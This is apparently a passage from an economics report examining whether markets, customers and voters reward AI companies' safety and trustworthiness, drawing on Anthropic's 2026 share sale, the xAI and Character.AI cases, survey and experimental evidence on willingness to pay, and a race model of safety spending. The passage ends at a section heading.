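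At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion, counting shares that it may still have to issue to employees and others. That was over 50% more than in May, but below the $2 trillion that investors had expected during the summer. The sale looks like a success compared with the November price range but a disappointment compared with those earlier hopes. Neither comparison shows how much trust in the company affected the price.

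Partners provided $26 billion, or about 22% of the money Anthropic received. They were the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC, along with Google and Microsoft. Most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, or supply companies that do. Their investments may therefore reflect confidence in their own future sales as much as trust in Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares opened as much as 34% above the sale price on November 19 and closed at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 1,100 points, or roughly 2%, the same day (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*). Anthropic's shares did better than the market, but the company raised no extra money from the rise. It would have raised about $15 billion more if it had sold its shares to the public at $97.

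The first-day rise isn't an abnormal return in the usual sense either, because it is measured from $83, a price that Anthropic and its banks chose. Banks often set the price low enough for the shares to rise at first. Scarcity may also have contributed to the rise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Investors who wanted to own part of a frontier AI company had few choices, whatever they thought of Anthropic's safety record.

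The gain soon disappeared. On the second day, Anthropic's shares fell and Nvidia's dropped 14% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). By then Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since October 6, and the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq 100, had lost 17.9%. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price before the market opened on November 24 (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*).

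### A statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

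Other people who had once supported Anthropic were also losing trust in it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety concerns spoke to them.

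The sale still went ahead above the proposed range, so the statement probably didn't seriously limit Anthropic's access to money, at least in the short term. But the sale was so heavily oversubscribed that a considerable loss of demand could have gone unnoticed. Even if half of the earlier orders had disappeared, the rest would still have covered the enlarged sale about three times over. Anthropic might have been able to charge more than $83 without the criticism, and there is no earlier market price to check this against.

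Investors also already knew about much of the criticism. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus covered risks, including the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Someone who had read those pages and still wanted shares had little reason to change their mind when outside experts were worried too.

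The critics were mainly judging whether Anthropic would protect the public, so investors could also agree with them and still buy shares if they expected the company to make money. The accusation that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI might even attract someone who expected the winner of that race to make a fortune. A shareholder can't escape a worldwide catastrophe by choosing a different company's shares, so the worst risks give investors little reason to prefer a safer developer.

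The statement could still affect funding later, for example if it helps persuade researchers to leave or politicians to restrict AI development. An event study covering only a few days would not measure these later effects.

Researchers could also easily find a false effect. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell by up to 13% that day, to about $76, with no clear cause. Someone looking for evidence that investors punish unsafe behaviour could connect the two events. But the shares were back to about $83 at the next day's close, which by the same reasoning would imply that investors had already forgiven Anthropic. To avoid such errors, researchers should choose which events to study before they look at the prices.

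### The shares rise after a training delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% that day and closed at $106.45, their highest close so far, according to TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* (2026). On its face, the rise suggests that investors reward safety.

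The market's own rise explains little of the gain. Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, which is far too short a time to estimate how closely its shares follow the market. The table therefore uses several comparisons, with market figures from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026):

| Comparison | Change on November 30 (%) | Anthropic's rise minus that change (points) |
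|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 0.65 | 15.2 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45 | 14.4 |
| Twice the Nasdaq Composite's change | 2.90 | 13.0 |
| Alphabet | 7.35 | 8.5 |

Subtracting the Nasdaq's change leaves 14.4 points of Anthropic's rise, or 13 if Anthropic usually moves twice as much as the Nasdaq. Alphabet is a closer match than the Nasdaq because it also develops frontier models. However, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so Anthropic's rise may have pushed up Alphabet's shares, and subtracting Alphabet's gain could remove some of the effect. Xinhua instead attributes Alphabet's gain to a favourable review of a new Gemini model by the investment bank Jefferies.

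The 14.4-point abnormal return was worth about $240 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, more than three times the company's annualized third-quarter sales. If the delay caused all of it, investors valued six weeks of extra safety work at $240 billion, which is hard to believe.

News about encryption is a more likely cause. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption using AI. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company planned an announcement about the security of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers the rumours a particularly important reason for the rise. Investors may have seen such a discovery as proof of how capable Anthropic's models were.

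Other share price movements fit this explanation. The cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10.1% and 8.3% that day. Investors who expected encryption to become less secure might expect businesses to spend more on protection, but it's hard to see why a delay at Anthropic would have that effect. Anthropic's shares kept rising that week and reached $123.18 during trading on December 3, when encryption was still in the news, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

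Nolan reports that on November 30 the shares were up about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. They gained roughly another 8% before the close. Investors sometimes take hours to digest a long essay, but later news probably contributed to the second rise. Minute-by-minute prices around each announcement could separate the causes better than daily prices can.

Some of the news about the delay was also already public. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was the same delay, investors had known about most of it for at least 11 days. They might still have learned something from the announcement, such as how seriously Amodei took the problem.

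Anthropic's shares were also recovering from a slump. They rose 10.98% on November 27, the previous trading day, while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The difference is an abnormal return of 8.7 points on a day when Anthropic had not announced the delay. On November 30, data-storage companies gained even more than Alphabet, with Seagate up 10.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes several large AI-related shares winning back earlier losses.

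Price moves in a share this volatile are a poor measure of an announcement's effect. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, a rise of at least 14.4 points would happen by chance on about one day in thirteen. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.1% found for security breaches would take about 100 similar announcements.

The rise is better evidence against a heavy penalty for short delays. If the announcement had cut Anthropic's value by 5%, other news would have had to raise it by about 20% to produce the same result. This is possible, given the encryption rumours, but a small effect in either direction seems more likely.

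An abnormal return caused entirely by the delay could still have several explanations. Investors might think that extra work on security makes theft or an accident less likely. They might infer that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its rivals to wait, or that its next model is unusually powerful. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, which may have reassured anyone who feared bad news. None of these reactions would have brought Anthropic more money that day, because it had already completed its share sale.

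### The Pentagon dispute and the next funding round

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a clearer example of how a company can lose an important group's trust and still raise money. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. About two weeks later, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models led to the federal ban on its technology and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

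The Pentagon normally reserves this designation for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). It could affect more than the government's own purchases, because military contractors had to consider whether they could still use Claude in that work. Anthropic said the designation could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

Any damage from the dispute was too small to stop Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose 144%, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. But growth this fast could hide a large loss of sales. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $1 billion of sales in the second quarter, revenue would otherwise have grown by 166%, and an outsider who saw only the actual figure would still call the quarter a great success. Some customers may also have bought more because they approved of the refusal,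 but they can't be told apart in the accounts from the much larger number who simply wanted a good coding tool.

In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. They knew about the dispute, which was still in the courts when Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale a few days later. The loss of the government's trust therefore didn't stop large investors from providing more than twice as much money as in February.

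The dispute may still have harmed Anthropic, and investors may not have admired its stand. They may have expected the company to win in court or settle. They also had new reasons to invest, including demand for its coding products and for Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. A company with slower growth might have had much more trouble after the same designation.

### Revenue growth or a premium for trust?

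If investors had become much more willing to pay for Anthropic's trustworthiness, they might have paid a higher revenue multiple, which is the company's valuation divided by its annualised revenue. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May. The November figure uses Sacra's estimate for the end of October.

| Date | Valuation ($bn) | Annualised revenue ($bn) | Multiple |
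|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27.1 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 20.5 |
| November 2026, at $83 a share | 1,490 | 80 | 18.6 |

Between February and May, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew to 3.4 times its February level and its valuation to 2.5 times. If the valuation had stayed at 27.1 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion in May. Revenue growth can therefore explain the whole increase in valuation without a growing premium for trust.

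A premium for trust could still exist, because a revenue multiple also depends on expected growth, profit margins and interest rates. Companies usually find it harder to keep tripling their sales as they get bigger, so investors had good reason to pay less per dollar of revenue in May. A small premium could have offset some of this decline without anyone noticing.

Trust can raise a valuation by lowering the cost of capital. Consider a simple company that will produce $1 billion of cash next year, growing 5% a year forever:

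value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If a company is expected to generate $1 billion in cash for investors next year, growing 5% a year indefinitely, and investors require a 10% return, it is worth $1 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20 billion. If greater trust lowers the required return to 9.5%, the value rises to $22.2 billion, a gain of 11%. Anthropic's growth is much faster and less predictable than this, but the example shows why a worthwhile benefit from trust could be hard to see next to a valuation that more than doubled in three months.

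Comparing rivals at similar dates removes some of the effect of market changes. OpenAI raised money early in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion from You and Bye's combined total of $30 billion leaves about $21 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI at the start of the year, so its valuation was about 41 times its revenue. Anthropic's valuation in February was only 27 times its revenue, despite its reputation for caution.

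Much of this gap may come from accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through partners as revenue, which lowers its multiple. The same method raised OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 40% in September. If it raised Anthropic's revenue by the same proportion, Anthropic's February multiple would be about 38 without it. OpenAI's multiple would be somewhat lower if its revenue grew between January and its funding round. The two multiples would then be too close to show a premium for either company.

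### xAI raises money during the Grok image scandal

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make real women and children in photographs appear undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.

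On January 6, while the scandal was growing, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, more than its $15 billion target. The investors included Nvidia, which sells the chips xAI needed. In early February, SpaceX agreed to buy xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

The scandal damaged trust among the public and several governments. Most of the people it harmed were not xAI's paying customers, so xAI could keep its revenue. The company also had little revenue to lose, with annualised sales below $1 billion before the acquisition. Its shareholders were relying on its future growth and on its founder, Elon Musk, who had a long record of raising money for expensive projects.

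The timing weakens the case as a test of investors' reactions. In November 2025, before the scandal, newspapers reported talks about a $15 billion round, and investors had probably agreed to most of the terms by the end of the year. The regulators' most serious actions came after the announcement. A scandal two months earlier might have reduced the amount or the price.

The SpaceX deal came after the scandal, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The two transactions show that public outrage won't necessarily cut off an AI company's funding, especially when its founder has another large company that can finance it.

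### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Investors once valued Character.AI, whose service lets people talk with invented characters, at over $1 billion. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, saying its chatbot had contributed to his death. Other families brought similar cases. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

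In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, about 3% of $1 billion, subject to court approval. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

Parents and state officials had lost trust in Character.AI, and the lawsuits may have made investors less willing to rescue it. Unlike most of the people in Grok's images, the children in these cases were the company's own users, so their families had an obvious company to sue. Character.AI also depended on teenagers for part of its audience. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which may have protected children but also removed potential paying customers.

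Character.AI had other problems too, and many start-ups fail without any scandal. In August 2024, before the first of these lawsuits, Google hired the company's founders and some of its researchers and licensed its technology. This left Character.AI with fewer people who could build competitive models, and it no longer tried to train models at the frontier. Meanwhile, larger companies offered general chatbots that could also play characters.

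The contrast with xAI can't show how much trust was worth to either company, because xAI had a wealthy founder, eager suppliers and a plan to compete at the frontier, while Character.AI had lost its founders and had no parent company to pay its bills. Lawsuits also cost a company money in legal fees and settlements, even if every investor still trusts it. The bankruptcy is better evidence that harming users can be expensive for a small AI company than that investors will abandon any developer the public distrusts.

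## Surveys, experiments and votes: what people will buy, fund or allow

A share price combines the judgements of many people who buy for different reasons. Researchers can separate those reasons by asking people directly, or by changing one feature of an offer and seeing what they choose. However, the stakes in these studies are usually small, and survey respondents can give an opinion without spending any money.

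### Trust is low but use is rising

In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies with decisions about the technology's development and use, the lowest share for any institution on the list. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result is unfavorable to the company, and other pollsters found much the same. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten of the 5,119 US adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in February were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In a CNN poll cited by ABC News, 69% trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

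Opinions of AI itself depend more on the wording. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited, but 37% chose the middle answer. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. The US is also unusually sceptical. Majorities in most of the 30 or so countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) see more benefits than drawbacks.

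More Americans are using AI. In Pew surveys reported by Gottfried and colleagues, the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it for them fell from 51% to 38%.

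Distrust of AI companies is probably common among people who use AI, too. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 60% lack confidence in the companies, at least 9% of adults must do both, and the real share is probably much larger. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants and found that only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users trust AI in general.

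People can use a product they distrust because giving it up would deprive them of its benefits but barely reduce the harm they fear it will do to society. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults, or about 60% of chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and just 16% expected a positive one.

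Using an AI product for free is also a weak sign of trust. Zou found that only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's have a paid plan, and an employer or school pays for some of those plans. According to Anthropic, heavy users trust AI companies more than other people do, but 74% of them want the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71% of all Americans.

### Trusting the product and trusting its maker

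A customer may trust an AI model to work and to protect private data without trusting its maker to limit harm to anyone else. Many surveys mix these kinds of trust together. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), for example, relies on a question about whether people trust a brand to do the right thing, which one person might take to mean protecting privacy and another might take to mean preventing cyberattacks.

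Trust in particular companies seems closely tied to using their products. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT placed Claude higher for trustworthiness, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Among Claude users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Either way, people can learn from daily use whether Claude writes good code, but very little about whether Anthropic would stop someone else from misusing it.

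Claude leads in trust but not in number of consumers. It is the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. A slightly larger share of Claude's users are on a paid plan (34%), but its users also have higher incomes than average and often use it for coding.

The public does care about harm to outsiders. When YouGov asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and only 27% chose slowing development for safety. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose these answers.

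A company can also lose trust among some groups and keep it among others. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

### What business buyers worry about

A few large businesses can matter more to a developer's revenue than millions of free users. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that in an early 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers, 55% named reliability, including false answers, as a challenge in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Both are mainly risks to the buyer.

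Problems that discourage businesses from adopting AI may not affect which supplier they choose. For example, buyers who think all AI models are equally unreliable may buy less AI without favouring any supplier. There are few good public surveys of why businesses chose a particular AI supplier. Sales figures don't show the reasons either, since Anthropic's rapid customer growth could come from better coding tools, greater trust or both.

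Companies' public statements about AI also emphasise customer concerns. Just Capital examined what 110 companies disclose about their use of AI and found that 37 mention customer privacy and data protection, but only 16 mention preventing harm, deception and manipulation. These disclosures show only which concerns companies choose to publicise, not what they buy.

Businesses have a reason to care about harm to some outsiders, such as their customers. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot could face complaints or lawsuits if the chatbot misleads them, so it may pay for a more careful model. But it loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital. Some buyers also want fewer restrictions, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic.

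### Would customers pay for safety?

Zou also tested what people would pay for privacy. Each participant made six choices between two invented AI subscriptions, with the option of refusing both. The plans varied at random in their price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar changed people's choices:

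monthly value of a feature = effect of the feature on choices ÷ effect of $1 on choices

A promise of no human review raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar in the monthly price lowered that chance by about 1 point. The promise was therefore worth about $11 a month, so a typical participant would find a $20 plan with human review about as attractive as a $31 plan without it.

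| Feature | Value ($ a month) | Choices in which it was the main reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11.20 | 29 |
| No sponsored answers | 6.46 | 16 |
| No training on conversations | 2.97 | 16 |
| Lower price | – | 38 |

People valued privacy more for sensitive tasks. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. But all the choices were hypothetical. Zou also left out the cases where people refused both plans, so the figures describe only people willing to choose a plan.

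None of the plans offered more protection for outsiders, and a customer who wants privacy might object to such protection. If a developer's staff read suspicious conversations to stop cyberattacks, outsiders would be safer, but customers would lose the feature they valued most in this experiment.

Trust may affect whether people pay for AI more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied demand for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Each additional unit on its measure of trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. This would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Among people willing to pay something, trust didn't reliably predict the amount. Worry about privacy didn't predict whether someone would pay. These are correlations, and people who trust AI may be more willing to pay because they expect it to work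 better.

Choice experiments that put a price on a frontier AI company's protection of outsiders are very hard to find, but suitable methods already exist. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid real money for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing the service could buy access at that cost. A higher bid didn't raise the price, so participants had no reason to hide what the subscription was worth to them. The experiment was about personalised models, but researchers could use the same method to sell two equally capable assistants, one with better safeguards against misuse by strangers.

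*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to testing safety. Participants who use a personalised assistant risk a data leak that lowers their later earnings, and they can say what they would pay for a label that guarantees no leak. Because the label protects the person who pays for it, the experiment doesn't measure concern for outsiders, which would require a leak that costs somebody else money.

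### Would investors accept lower returns?

Researchers know more about investors, mostly from experiments on climate change and charity. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues offered experienced Dutch investors a choice between two funds with the same risk and past returns, one of which also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. They changed the fees until they found how much more each investor would pay for the greener fund. They then invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly chosen participants, following that person's answers, and bought the promised emission reductions.

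On average, investors would pay an extra €45.67, or about 4.6% of the investment. But the amount barely depended on how much good the fund did. The researchers told one group that it would save half a tonne of carbon dioxide and another group that it would save five tonnes. They also ran a version in which the better fund had higher past returns instead of lower emissions:

| Advantage of the better fund | Extra fee for the smaller advantage (€) | Extra fee for an advantage ten times larger (€) |
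|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide saved: 0.5 or 5 tonnes | 42.49 | 48.78 |
| Past yearly return: 0.5 or 5 points higher | 12.82 | 121.22 |

Investors paid almost ten times as much for ten times the return, so they understood the method and could respond to numbers. But they paid 15% more for ten times the emission reductions, a difference that could be due to chance. About 95% of them remembered exactly how much carbon dioxide their fund would save. A separate group of 125 wealthy investors who specialised in funding social and environmental projects was just as insensitive to the size of the reductions.

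Investors responded a little more to a green fund's benefits when they could compare two funds side by side. They would then pay 28% more for the one that did ten times as much good. When the researchers cut both funds' benefits to a tenth, investors offered almost the same amounts, so they were paying for the better of the two funds regardless of how much good it did.

In a larger and more recent experiment, *Financing Climate Protection*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 1,219 German investors would pay about 20% more for ten times the climate benefit. Investors also paid more for a fund with a higher score, though the same fund could get five leaves out of five under a generous rating scheme and three under a stricter one. The strict label made investors more sensitive to the size of the benefit, and the generous one made them less sensitive.

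*The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investors care about the consequences of their own purchases. The 832 participants bid real money for shares in invented companies. Some companies gave part of their profit to a charity, some took money away from it, and others did neither. In the basic version, the charity gained or lost the same amount whether or not the participant bought the share.

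Participants still bid 37 cents more for each dollar a company gave to charity. They bid only 61 cents more for each extra dollar they would receive themselves, which suggests they weren't paying full attention. Adjusted for this, a dollar for charity was worth 61 cents to them (0.37 ÷ 0.61). In another version, where the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share, bids rose by 55 cents per dollar before this adjustment. The difference between 37 and 55 cents could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that investors care whether their purchase changes what the charity receives, although it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

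Unlike the Dutch investors, these participants paid more when the benefit was larger. The simplest explanation is that a dollar for charity is easier to compare with a dollar for oneself than a tonne of carbon dioxide is.

### From green funds to AI shares

If these preferences carry over to AI, some investors would accept a lower return to own a company they consider safe. As a rough upper estimate, if every buyer in Anthropic's share sale had paid the 4.6% premium from the Dutch experiment, the premium would account for about $5 billion of the $117.6 billion Anthropic received. That would fund a great deal of safety research, but Anthropic could spend it on compute instead.

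Investors might also pay about the same premium for a safety programme that prevented one serious accident as for one that prevented ten. They would find that difference much harder to judge than a difference in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. Safety spending is easier to measure, but it doesn't show how well the safety work succeeded. A company could therefore attract these investors with visible, inexpensive safety work, especially if a lenient rating scheme approved of it.

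The effect is probably smaller for real AI shares. The experiments kept financial returns equal and gave investors reliable information about the benefit. An investor choosing between Anthropic and Alphabet must compare very different businesses, and experts disagree about which developer is safer. Large funds also invest other people's money and may not feel free to give up returns. The stakes in the experiments were also small, with profits of at most $1 a share in the main charity experiment. Bids followed the same pattern when Bonnefon and colleagues made the amounts five times larger, but these were still only a few dollars.

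Investors may also overestimate what their money achieves. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2026) found that the typical small investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The typical academic expert estimated 2%, and the most common expert answer was zero. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares from another investor could similarly overestimate how much the purchase helps AI safety, since Anthropic gets none of the money.

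Direct evidence about AI is limited to surveys. Retail Insight Network reports that 79% of 1,001 Canadian small investors thought it important for companies they invest in to identify and reduce risks from AI. Half also thought it important to invest in AI development. These answers don't show what the investors would do if the safer company offered a lower return.

### Local votes on data centres

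Voters can restrict AI companies even if they aren't customers. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes were about local data centres, not AI safety. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Whatever people think of AI, they could vote against a data centre because of these local effects, or for one because it brings tax revenue. Better safeguards in a developer's models would do little to win over these voters, because they wouldn't reduce the electricity its data centres need.

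The results also do not show what most Americans think about data centres. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, and towns that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote. A developer that loses a vote may still be able to build elsewhere.

The votes could still affect funding. A company that loses a site it was counting on has to find other capacity, probably later and at a higher price, even if its customers and shareholders are happy.

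### What people say and what they do

In Zou's survey of AI users, more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This could mean the concern isn't very strong. About 60% also didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained models on their conversations. Among equally concerned users, those who did know had adopted more privacy protections. If customers know this little about what happens to their own conversations, they probably know even less about a company's safeguards against misuse by strangers.

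Surveys can also make people look more cautious than they are. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), most respondents said they would not share personal data in exchange for more personalised answers. Agreeing with a principle is easier than giving up a useful feature, so such responses are a poor basis for a company's revenue forecast.

Purchases also give an incomplete picture of what people want. A customer who leaves an unsafe developer loses a useful product, while almost everyone else keeps using it. A law applies to all developers at once, so the same person can reasonably pay for ChatGPT every month and vote for strict limits on AI. Investors who look only at sales could miss public support for those limits until they become law.

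## Economic models: when profit-seeking companies spend on safety

Voters and customers can punish a company for neglecting safety, but the company decides how much to spend on it. Economists study such decisions with models. They usually assume that a company wants to maximize profit, write down what safety costs it and what it gains, and work out what it would choose. These models can show which conditions would raise or lower spending, and whether those conditions are plausible for AI. They can't show how much any real company spends, because their numbers are mostly invented.

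### A close rival lowers the leader's safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of an AI race, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score wins:

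score = capability − safety level

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI matters.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity between companies could be purely financial. For example, a company that owes years of rent on chips might be ruined if a competitor took the market.

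Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival, Rowan, has 0.5. Both know this, and enmity is 0.8. If Larch chose a safety level of 0.6, Rowan could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. Rowan would then have almost a 20% chance of success, worth about 0.2. Letting Larch win would be worth only 0.12 to Rowan (a 60% chance of something it values at 0.2), so Rowan would take the risk. If Larch chose 0.5 instead, Rowan would get 0.1 either way and have no reason to cut its precautions. Larch can't go higher without losing the race, so:

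leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

| Larch's lead | Enmity | Larch's safety level | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 |

If investors gave Rowan enough money to close most of the gap, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 87.5%, even though neither company would be more reckless by temperament.

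Adding competitors also makes the race more dangerous here. If enmity is 0.8 and capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chances would be 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut its precautions.

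### Does safety always slow a company down?

Under the model's rule for who wins, each added unit of safety reduces competitiveness by one unit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that this loss matters less when capabilities vary widely, but never disappears.

The rule is about right for some safety work. Larch can't use the same chips to test one model and train the next at once. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

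Other safety work makes a product easier to sell, and a small change to the model allows for this. Suppose that customers' preference for safer products gives back a fraction v of the competitiveness that safety costs:

score = capability − (1 − v) × safety level

By the same reasoning, the leader's safety level becomes lead ÷ (enmity × (1 − v)). With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, Larch would double its safety level to 0.25 if v were one half. If v were seven-eighths, it would choose complete safety despite its close rival.

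So the grim result depends on v being small, which it probably is for precautions that protect outsiders. The race model applies less well to precautions that customers want for themselves.

There is some evidence that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general attitude to risk didn't fully explain these choices. But the rules of the game made unsafe development faster, so the experiment tested how people react to a trade-off between speed and safety and couldn't show whether AI companies face one.

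### When a disaster would ruin every company

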